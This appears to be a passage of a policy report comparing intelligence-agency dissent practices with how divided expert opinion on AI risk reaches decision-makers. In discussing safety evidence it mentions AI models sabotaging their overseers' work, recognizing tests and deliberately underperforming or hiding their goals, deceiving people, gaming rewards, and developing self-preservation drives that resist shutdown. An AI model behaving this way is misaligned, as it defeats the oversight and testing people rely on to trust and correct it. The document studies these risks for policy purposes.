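A reader should first find out which evidence the two sides share. A dissent based on new information deserves more weight than one that only interprets the shared evidence differently. On Ukraine, for example, INR had information of its own from a survey of Russian speakers in the east of the country. Some expected them to welcome the invaders, but INR found that they were likely to resist. If both sides have the same reports, the reader needs to know which report or assumption they interpret differently.

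A reader should then ask who has the relevant expertise, and on which part of the question. In the dispute over the tubes, the Energy Department knew the most about centrifuges and the Army knew about rockets. But the Army was still mistaken, so a reader should also ask what the experts examined.

It also helps to know what each side stands to gain. The Air Force wanted money for missiles and bombers when it gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength. Similarly, Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan administration official, complained that INR's work reflected the policy preferences of the State Department's career staff. A motive does not refute an argument, and the majority may have motives too. The CIA, for example, had more than a year of its own papers on the tubes to defend. But if an agency would probably have taken the same position whatever the evidence, a reader learns little from the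 position itself and can only weigh the reasons for it. A dissent that goes against the agency's own interest deserves more attention.

Finally, a reader can ask what observation would settle the dispute. In the dispute over the tubes, a comparison with the Italian rocket would have helped. When the agencies can name a practical check, an official can order it before choosing between their views. If they can't name one, they may be arguing about a definition, as in much of the 2020 dispute over whether Chinese messages counted as election influence. More intelligence is unlikely to resolve that kind of disagreement.

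Readers can't answer these questions about a dissent that gives only a conclusion. Michael Vance, who now heads INR, told senators in written answers before his appointment that policymakers should see the reasoning and confidence behind each competing judgment (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Department of State Intelligence and Research Mission and Resources*, 2026).

### The case for a single pooled probability

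Some researchers would instead combine everyone's views into one number, usually by averaging them or using a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen. There are good arguments for this. Individual errors partly cancel out if they point in different directions. An official who receives one number cannot pick whichever agency supports a decision they have already made. Someone can also check later how accurate the numbers were, which nobody has done for dissents.

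Pooling forecasts has worked well on some questions. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, researchers asked a crowd to predict disease outbreaks. Judging by the published scores, the crowd's probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about four to seven percentage points, depending on how finely the researchers grouped the forecasts.

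The evidence from intelligence agencies is less settled. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared written intelligence reports with the intelligence community's own prediction market. The reports gave their forecasts in words, so analysts read them and assigned probabilities. The market was more accurate. But a reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, notes that the same analysts also made personal forecasts, which were as accurate as the market's before reading the reports and slightly more accurate afterward. The probabilities they assigned to the reports also closely tracked their own opinions, so the study may not have measured the reports' accuracy properly.

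Pooling can also make disagreement easier. The psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead research on a forecasting tournament sponsored by the intelligence community's research agency. In Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*, she said that teams could discuss their reasons but submit their forecasts anonymously, and called this "teamwork that protects dissent". An analyst who would never persuade a nervous boss to take a footnote could enter a low forecast. But a reader of anonymous forecasts cannot tell whether the low one came from the centrifuge expert.

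A simple average also ignores where the opinions came from. In the example above, each agency in favor of the claim would put it at 67 percent on its own evidence, and each agency against would put it at 33 percent. The average of the six is about 56 percent in every row of the table, while the correct answer ranges from 33 to 80 percent. Some forecasters move averages further from 50 percent because each person knows something different. This adjustment would help if all six agencies had worked independently, but if the four in favor had relied on one analysis, it would move the average further from the correct answer.

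An average is also meaningless if people have answered different questions. If one analyst counts open criticism of a candidate as "influence" and another doesn't, the average of their probabilities doesn't estimate the probability of influence under either definition.

Pooling is most useful when many people make separate forecasts of a clearly defined event and the outcomes arrive soon enough to show how reliable the forecasts are. It loses the most information when a few agencies share evidence, one of them has special expertise, or a further check could settle the matter. An estimate can print both a pooled probability and the dissents. If officials in 2002 had read that there was a 60 percent chance the tubes were for centrifuges, they would have known the question was open, but they would still have needed Energy's reasons to know that they should compare the tubes with Iraq's own rockets.

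## How is divided expert judgment on AI risk reported to decision-makers?

Experts disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) even more widely than the agencies disagreed about Iraq's aluminum tubes. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Officials can learn about such disagreements from two international reports, studies of expert opinion, and what AI companies publish about their own models. The two reports mostly state that experts disagree, without stating who disagrees or by how much.

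### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 wanted a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to produce it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. It covers "general-purpose" AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task, and focuses on risks from the most capable systems, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and humans losing control of AI.

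More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as chair. Several groups then commented on the draft: an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from charities and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The writers used these comments "where appropriate".

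Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the text, much as the Director of National Intelligence does for an estimate. But according to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor or government. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could endanger civilization, and Arvind Narayanan, who is skeptical of such warnings. The list of contributors includes both men but doesn't show what either thinks of the conclusions.

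The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) began with a rule on dissent similar to the practice Sherman Kent knew from US intelligence estimates. The chair first seeks consensus with the Expert Advisory Panel and makes the final decision if that fails. Panel members then see a near-final draft, and any who still disagree can have their views noted "as footnotes or at an appendix".

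Only panel members, whom governments and international organizations nominate, have this right, so it does not extend to writers or senior advisers. The rule does not specify whether a footnote must name the dissenter or give reasons.

It is unclear whether the rule still applies. The UK government (2025) stated that the first full edition followed the agreed procedures, but their section on disputes covered only that edition, and the procedures were due for review before the next one. The 2026 edition's account of its process describes feedback but does not mention footnotes for dissenters.

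Under the same procedures, the writers were also supposed to acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". This is more demanding than the US directive on analytic standards, which does not require analysts to explain their differences. The writers have sometimes done less. Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key* quotes the contributors to the 2025 edition as saying they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". That statement gives officials a reason for caution but doesn't identify the questions.

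The 2026 executive summary's passage on how AI might develop by 2030 is more informative. Bengio and colleagues write that "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically". They say a shortage of data or energy could cause a slowdown or plateau, and AI systems speeding up AI research could cause an acceleration.

An official who reads this learns what might happen and roughly why, but not how likely each outcome is. An expert who puts the chance of a plateau at 80 percent and one who puts it at 5 percent could both accept the sentence. "Plausible" therefore has the same fault as "a serious possibility", the phrase that troubled Kent. But Bengio and colleagues tried to be more specific in this edition by drawing on scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research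 Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters.

The summary of recent developments is similarly unclear. It reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The 2007 Iran estimate explained that it used that phrase for improbable events with serious consequences. In the summary, a reader cannot tell whether the companies thought such help was unlikely or had no idea how likely it was.

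### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and the panel may not examine military uses of AI. In March 2026 the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

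Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI are jointly responsible for its judgments. The UN says it does not review or approve the panel's findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support. No official can therefore impose a conclusion on the panel. However, Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* objects that the panel has not explained how it ensures its independence from industry or governments.

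The resolution does not provide for dissents. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had suggested a separate advisory council that could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and change its wording by a two-thirds vote, but the General Assembly did not create one.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI released its first findings on July 1, 2026, and plans a comprehensive report for 2027. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's job as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. But the disclaimer states only that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that members need not endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral [presumably 'unanimous'], agreement". Readers cannot tell which findings members objected to,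 or how many objected.

The panel is equally vague about experts outside it, and its wording is no more informative than "most agencies judge". A passage on elections describes fake recordings of politicians and a vote that Romania's constitutional court annulled. The panel writes that some experts associate recent cases with interference that used AI, while "others contest that characterization".

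The panel reports disagreement about the economy better. It explains that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ because forecasters make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. An official can act on this explanation, for example by asking for data on adoption.

The panel is less careful about jobs. It cites a relative fall of about 15 percent in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect. It treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers workers aged 22 to 25, and the panel mentions no age limit for the Danish data, so the two studies may have measured different groups. Later in the report, the panel concedes that research does not yet allow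 a clear conclusion about the effects on jobs.

The explanation of the productivity forecasts appears near the end, in a section on gaps in the evidence. The executive summary doesn't mention that experts disagree. It warns of possible catastrophic outcomes and says that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. Those warnings may be justified, but a minister who reads only the summary would not learn that some AI researchers consider such fears exaggerated.

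Some of the same people worked on both international reports, so an official should also not treat agreement between them as two independent opinions. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two of the UN panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report.

### Studies of why experts disagree

The reports above start from published research and mention disagreement along the way. A few researchers have instead studied the disagreement itself.

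Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. So that everyone answered the same question, he defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows five of them, with the average rating for each group.

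| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
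| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field found two clusters of answers. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and people in the other saw it as an agent that humans might not be able to control. In the table, safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect AI systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. They differed from the others much more on whether people could still switch such a system off.

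This is a useful lead for an official, but the evidence for it is thin. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship program that Field belonged to. Every average he gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

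Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain concepts. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The respondents least worried about catastrophe knew the least about such concepts, and Field concludes that explaining these concepts better should come first.

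The skeptics' unfamiliarity doesn't show that they are wrong. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks, so the worry may have come before the knowledge. The safety researchers also knew somewhat less than the others about some standard machine learning methods. These correlations don't show whether skeptics change their minds after studying the arguments, which an official would want to know.

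In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025, revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong instead studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers and executives have appeared. They used several AI language models to extract each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and to sort the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where their premises conflicted.

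On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both considered human extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do, but they disagreed about how fast its abilities would grow and whether people could recover from a failure. The debate over AI companions was more about what counts as a genuine human connection and how much that matters.

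Evidence may eventually settle a disagreement about causes but is unlikely to settle one about values, so the distinction matters to anyone deciding what to do about a dispute.

The researchers also paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and checked whether one person could consistently hold both.

| Topic | Pairs compared | Pairs that contradicted each other |
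|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82% |
| Employment | 2,358 | 37% |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 26% |

Most of the apparent disagreement about jobs was therefore between compatible claims. For example, one guest might say that AI will create wealth and another that it will put some people out of work. On existential risk, the opposing sides usually contradicted each other.

The thousands of pairs make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 9,182 pairs on existential risk come from only 193 conclusions, and a talkative guest contributes to many pairs. One host also chose the guests, so the percentages don't describe AI experts in general.

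For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker left unstated. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers, but a speaker might still reject a premise that a model attributed to them. Koçak and colleagues did not try to judge whose premises were true.

Their main finding matches that of earlier work that used a very different method. In a project run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts with opposing views on AI risk spent weeks trying to work out why they disagreed. Koçak and colleagues report that participants in such work differed mainly in their forecasts and in how they thought about causes, intelligence and control, and that their views hardly converged. If even long discussions don't bring experts to agreement, officials will probably have to make decisions before the dispute is settled.

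### Company reports and outside reviewers

AI companies know much more about their newest models than outside experts do. The UN panel complained in its preliminary report that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share. Experts can't write a strong dissent without the evidence, and analysts outside the CIA similarly lacked the evidence they needed to dissent strongly about Curveball.

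According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 explaining how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts are voluntary. Each company judges the risks itself, and outsiders can challenge its judgment effectively only if the company gives them access.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an outside reviewer such access in 2025. That October it published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the work of the people using or overseeing them. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. It published the report alongside a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR agreed with the overall risk assessment but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic acknowledged those doubts when it announced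 the report.

METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion but doubted some of the arguments for it, much as the Energy Department did with the judgment on Iraq's nuclear program. Someone who reads only about the endorsement could discount METR's doubts, as officials discounted Energy's. It would help to know whether the conclusion would still hold without the arguments METR doubted.

Such reviews may become more common. In September 2026, several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes internal and external reviews of their work, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The article does not mention any requirement to publish the findings.

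### Is there a US intelligence estimate on AI risk?

A search of public sources found no national intelligence estimate on AI risk and no sign that anyone had requested one. This is weak evidence that none exists, because estimates are normally secret.

The agencies have addressed AI in other documents. The director's office released its yearly overview of threats to the United States on March 18, 2026, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called AI a major subtheme and noted that the overview covered AI's use in combat and its economic importance but left out disinformation. The overview described China as the "most capable competitor" and said that China aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, according to The Cipher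 Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*. Because the overview covers many threats, it is a poor substitute for an estimate devoted to AI.

In mid-2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also warned publicly that it expected the most advanced AI models to be capable of large-scale cyberattacks within months, according to The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?* The forecast is unusually specific, and officials would benefit from knowing whether any agency thought the models would take years to reach that point.

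On October 4, 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Trump's preferred term for AI is "super intelligence"). Clayton would also be responsible for any intelligence estimate on AI risk. The force's other announced members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff.

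The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. The report will differ from an intelligence estimate because it will cover US policy, which estimates usually leave out, and because Trump has told the force to ensure that America continues to lead in AI. Clayton has already rejected calls for a pause in AI development, telling CNBC that no American should consider it a good strategy. Published accounts of the force describe no way for a member or agency to record a dissent.

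### How the methods compare

The table compares the published methods on four points.

| Source | Who owns the judgment? | Does it name dissenters? | Does it give their reasons? | Does the summary show the disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | The chair | The 2024 rules allowed footnotes but did not require names | The 2024 rules asked for them; the summary gives brief causes for different outcomes | As a range of possible outcomes |
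| United Nations panel | The 40 members jointly | No; it refers to "some experts" | Sometimes, as with productivity forecasts | No |
| Field | Nobody; he reports individual answers | No; he groups them by occupation | Only as ratings of fixed statements | Yes, as two clusters of belief |
| Koçak and colleagues | Nobody; they compare individual arguments | Yes, in their examples | Yes, including reasons the models inferred | Yes, by type of disagreement |
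| Anthropic's pilot report | Anthropic | Yes, METR | Yes, in a separate review | Anthropic's announcement mentioned METR's doubts |

The two international reports have someone responsible for their conclusions but give little idea of who disagrees. The two academic studies explain the disagreement much better but give officials no main judgment to act on. Anthropic's report with METR's review comes closest to an intelligence estimate with a dissent attached, though it covers only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic arranged the review itself.

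## Which intelligence practices would work for AI risk, and which would not?

A report on AI risk could include most of what makes dissents useful in an intelligence estimate, often by adding a few sentences. The institutions behind the estimate would be harder to copy, because the AI field has no fixed list of agencies with a right to dissent and no director who decides among them.

Several published proposals would apply some of these practices to AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wanted dissenting footnotes in the UN panel's reports. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a channel for dissent inside a possible US government project to build AGI. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues for building consensus instead. The case for applying the other practices to AI is an inference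 from how they have worked in intelligence and climate science.

### One accountable owner

A text that many people must approve tends to become vague, which is why Kent wanted the director to be responsible for the main judgment and the agencies to be free to challenge it. In its directive, ODNI tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", but a committee of 40 equals would find that instruction hard to carry out.

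For AI, somebody would have to sign a specific judgment and answer for it later. Bengio comes close to doing this as chair of the International AI Safety Report, but the report's disclaimer means readers can't treat the text as his opinion. The person who signs should also not be in charge of the systems under review. Similarly, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that in a government project, one team estimate the probability of catastrophe and a separate team manage the risk.

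No scientist has the authority to state what the field thinks about AI, whereas US law gives the director authority over an estimate. A government would get a very different main judgment if it chose Yampolskiy as owner than if it chose LeCun. The choice would matter a great deal because officials such as Powell tend to follow the main judgment. An owner still seems worth having, provided that the report presents the judgment as the owner's, not the field's.

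### Named dissents with reasons

Readers can't tell from "some experts disagree" who disagrees or why, and "most agencies judge" has the same fault. A useful dissent on AI risk would include a rival judgment, the reason for it, the dissenter's expertise and the evidence the dissenter has seen.

Names work differently in AI, though, because readers who see a famous researcher's name may react to the researcher's reputation instead of the argument. When readers see INR's name, they know which institution reviewed the evidence and can ask it for more. The prospect of being named also discourages dissent, even among governments. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval*, a study of how governments negotiate climate reports, that delegates are reluctant to be named in the published summaries and usually ask to have their reservations put in the minutes.

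Reports could get around this by describing dissenters without naming them, though that is an inference and not a published proposal. An official would learn more about how seriously to take a dissent from the phrase "two of the four reviewers who tested the unreleased model" than from two surnames. But outsiders could not check those reviewers for conflicts of interest.

### Likelihood and confidence

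The National Intelligence University paper lists the 2002 Iraq estimate among those that used confidence levels without explaining them. Reports on AI similarly use "plausible" and "could not rule out" without explaining them. Their writers could define an event and a deadline, give a probability, and describe the evidence in a separate sentence.

Nobody has frequency data for an unprecedented event, so a number will look more solid than it is. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues complained in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that numerical estimates in climate reports had become anchored in policymakers' minds. That is a good reason to give a range, or to admit that the evidence doesn't support a number, but not to use vague words, which only hide the guesswork.

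### Required alternatives

Members of an expert panel can all make the same mistake, as the agencies did about Iraq's chemical weapons. An AI report would therefore have to identify the assumptions its judgment depends on and explain what would follow if they were wrong.

Much of the evidence that a model is safe comes from tests. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may recognize when it is being tested, and may then deliberately underperform or hide its goals. A report that judges a model safe should therefore explain how much of its case would still hold if the model had recognized the tests. The 2002 estimate needed a similar explanation of how much of its case depended on the tanker trucks.

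An aluminum tube has only a few plausible uses, but people can imagine many futures for AI, so drafters could fill pages with alternatives that none of them takes seriously. It would be reasonable to include only alternatives that would change what an official should do.

A second team working separately on the same test data might be a better check than a list. Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* cites an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from identical evidence. An official who received only one group's answer would not have known how much it depended on which group was asked.

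### Indicators that would change the judgment

If AI experts agreed in advance which observations would raise or lower their estimates, they would find it harder to skip a useful check, as the CIA did with the Italian rocket.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests some indicators of how hard alignment (making powerful AI systems behave as intended) will be. It is probably hard if researchers keep struggling to stop models from deceiving people or earning rewards without doing the intended task, and probably easier if their fixes keep working as models get larger.

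Some theories make it difficult to choose an indicator. Experts who fear that a capable model will hide its aims and experts who think the model is safe both expect it to behave well in tests, so good behavior can't settle their dispute. If the worried experts then treat good behavior as a sign of concealment, their argument resembles the CIA's claim that the rocket explanation was a cover story. Their suspicion may be correct, but experts who can't name any observation that would change their judgment should say so, so that officials know more tests of the same kind won't help.

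### Keeping dissents in the short version

*The Politics of Approval*, a chapter on how governments approve climate reports, says that the summaries for policymakers circulate most widely and that their sentences end up in ministers' speeches and news coverage. A dissent that appears only in the full text will not reach most of the people who hear those speeches or follow that coverage.

A simple rule would require every version of a report that gives the main judgment to include any important dissent and at least one reason for it. ODNI's directive has no such rule, although it states that customers should receive the message the analyst intended to send. The rule is an inference from the 2002 white paper, which omitted the dissenting agencies' names. Of the six practices, it would be the easiest for AI reports to adopt.

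One sentence of judgment followed by one sentence of dissent can look like an even split. Report writers can't stop a press office or a newspaper from dropping the dissent, but they can at least write the one-page version themselves and let dissenters approve the sentence that describes their view.

### How AI experts differ from intelligence agencies

The US intelligence community consists of eighteen designated agencies, but there is no agreed list of AI experts, or rule for whether a biologist who studies weapons has the same standing as an engineer who builds models. Whoever chooses the participants also influences which view becomes the main judgment and which becomes a dissent. Critics of Team B made this complaint about its panel on Soviet aims.

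Access to evidence is also less equal in AI than in intelligence. Intelligence agencies share a great deal of secret reporting, although they sometimes keep things from one another, as the CIA did with its doubts about Curveball. Confidentiality agreements may prevent an AI company's employees from describing a model that no academic has seen. A host would have to give all reviewers the same test results before inviting dissents. Otherwise officials could not tell whether two experts disagreed about the evidence or had seen different evidence.

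Experts also mean different things by the same words. METR's *AGI* quotes a 1997 definition under which AI would have to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that now needs human intelligence. Field's survey asked about AI that does research better than the best human scientists. A system could fit Field's description but fail the 1997 definition because it couldn't do factory work. So two experts could agree about everything AI will do by 2035 and still disagree about whether AGI will exist. A host would have to settle definitions before collecting judgments, as the terms of reference should do for an intelligence estimate.

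Intelligence agencies have budgets to protect, but their analysts rarely own shares in what they assess. AI researchers may hold company stock, hope for a job at a leading company, or depend on donors who fund work on catastrophic risk. These interests favor different conclusions, so the host of an AI risk assessment should ask all contributors, not only those from industry, to disclose them.

Finally, investigators searched Iraq and resolved the dispute over the tubes within two years of the estimate, but a forecast that humans will lose control of AI could remain unverified for decades. If no disaster happens, the pessimists can credit the precautions. A host could also ask for short-term forecasts and score them, but an expert who is good at predicting next year's test results may still be wrong about an unprecedented catastrophe.

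### The climate panel's rule

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments, is a useful second model because it also draws on scientists who have no permanent seats. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), authors should identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support" and the arguments for them. They must also record views that are scientifically valid but can't be reconciled with the consensus.

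This rule suits reporting on AI risk well because, unlike the intelligence rule, it protects a view rather than an agency. None of the authors has to hold the view, and nobody has to risk a career by signing it.

The weakness is that the lead authors judge whether challenges to their own text are valid. As a check, the panel normally appoints two to four review editors for each chapter, who can't be authors or reviewers of the same material. The editors must ensure that the report reflects genuine controversies and that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain. The panel later publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, so outsiders can see which objections the authors rejected. An AI report could copy these checks almost unchanged.

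A related rule applies when governments and scientists meet to approve an IPCC report and can't reach consensus. Principle 10 of the IPCC's governing principles requires differing views to be "explained and, upon request, recorded". Scientific differences go in the report, and differences about policy or procedure go in the record of the meeting. AI reports need the same separation, because an expert can oppose a pause in AI development without disputing anyone's estimate of the risk.

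The right to record a differing view has had little effect on the climate panel's summaries. Hulme reports that the procedures allow formal minority reports on these summaries but that participants rarely use them. Governments approve each summary line by line, usually over a week, and De Pryck explains that they sometimes agree to delete a disputed passage instead of recording the dispute. They nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the panel's 2014 synthesis report, but relented after the authors threatened to resign. Bommasani writes that scientists can veto changes that don't reflect the scientific consensus. This veto is weaker protection against deletions, because a report can lose an accurate sentence without becoming inaccurate.

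The approval process also has benefits. De Pryck considers it one of the main reasons policymakers regard the panel's reports as legitimate, and most of the governments' comments make the text clearer. But governments don't always accept everything they approve. In 2018 the United States had a statement put in the meeting's record that its approval of a summary did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

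The process is also slow. Jim Skea, the panel's chair, showed a slide at a meeting in Athens that read "Consensus is hard work!" (Skea, 2025). Later that year the panel's members again failed to agree on a timeline for their next reports, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Many wanted the reports in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, while others wanted more time to review drafts. An AI report that took this long would describe obsolete systems. AI reports would probably do better to copy the panel's rule for chapters but leave out line-by-line approval by governments, even though some governments would then feel less bound by the result.

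### False balance and forced consensus

Printing dissents can make a small minority look larger than it is. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told people how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from one expert on each side. These participants distinguished less clearly between issues with more and less expert agreement, although everyone had seen the same counts. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that people who read the comments were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

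Those results are evidence against including reasons with dissents, because the reasons seem to cause the distortion. They also cast doubt on a common remedy, in which journalists quote both sides and add where most experts stand. *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* calls this "weight of evidence" reporting and says the BBC uses it. Koehler's participants had even better information than such reporting provides, yet their estimates were still distorted. But the experiments measured what people thought experts believed. An official who slightly overestimates the size of a minority but understands its argument may still make a better decision than one who knows only the count.

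Suppose 40 reviewers consider whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and 36 conclude that it could not. Three disagree because they watched novices use the model in a laboratory, and one disagrees because he believes that all AI is dangerous. Giving both sides equal space would exaggerate the disagreement, but reporting only the count would leave out the best evidence. The report should give the count, explain what the three saw, and omit the fourth reviewer's argument because it isn't about this model. The IPCC's requirement of significant scientific or technical support would justify that choice, as long as the editors judge an argument by its quality and not by how many people make it.

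The opposite danger is that authors leave out whatever they can't agree on. IEEE Spectrum reported that the climate panel sometimes omitted hotly debated items to get its main points across. The best-known case is the panel's 2007 projection of sea-level rise. According to Hulme, the climate scientist James Hansen said the projection was too low because the panel had discounted new and still uncertain research on how ice sheets move. Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that policymakers also needed to understand the extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or play down.

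The dispute over AI risk is mainly about extreme possibilities, and forced consensus could distort a report's account of them in either direction. A panel might omit catastrophe because some members find it far-fetched, or warn of it without mentioning their view, as the executive summary of the UN panel's report did. Forced consensus seems the greater danger on the broad question of catastrophic risk, where experts are divided, but false balance is a greater danger on narrow technical questions where nearly all specialists agree.

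### The case for consensus

Bommasani argues that AI policy lacks any real process for forming scientific consensus and that NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, should provide one. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024. Bommasani thinks researchers would accept a process open to so many of them, and policymakers would trust the conference's reputation. Bommasani proposes starting with small trials: a year-round working group, a category of papers for reaching agreement, and debates with surveys before and after the conference.

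The proposed topics are narrower than the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. They include which tests of AI models are reliable enough for regulators to use, and how to decide which models a law should cover. An executive order under President Biden required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good guide to risk.

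Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before decades of work brought them together. People with opposing views can agree on better measurements, or on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty. The reply is strong where the dispute is about measurement, and it supports the case for agreed indicators.

Seeking consensus works less well for estimating the size of the risk. Bommasani's example of success is the agreement that experts should judge the release of open AI models by "marginal" risk, the risk they add to what people can already do with other tools. Experts still disagree about how large that added risk is, which is what an official deciding whether to restrict a release most needs to know. Bommasani also acknowledges that a focus on consensus can exclude extreme possibilities, and that AI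 experts disagree most about extreme risks.

Hulme describes the philosopher Boaz Miller's three conditions for treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and the people who agree have diverse social backgrounds. AI researchers would struggle to meet the first two on catastrophic risk. A conference with a lot of funding and attendees from industry might also fail to meet the third.

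The two approaches can still work together. NeurIPS could seek agreement on definitions and tests, and an estimate with dissents could then report what different experts conclude from the results. Bommasani's plan for surveys and debates would help identify those dissents. This division of labor is an inference, and Bommasani might resist part of it, having warned that parallel efforts could fragment the search for consensus.

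### Who could host the process?

| Possible host | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | It has a responsible chair and once had a rule for dissenting footnotes | It is unclear whether that rule still applies |
| UN panel | Its members serve fixed terms and disclose conflicts of interest | It has no single owner and no provision for dissents |
| NeurIPS | It can reach more AI researchers than the other hosts | It depends on the AI industry for much of its funding |
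| National Intelligence Council | It has long experience with dissents and can use secret evidence | The director can dismiss its members at will |

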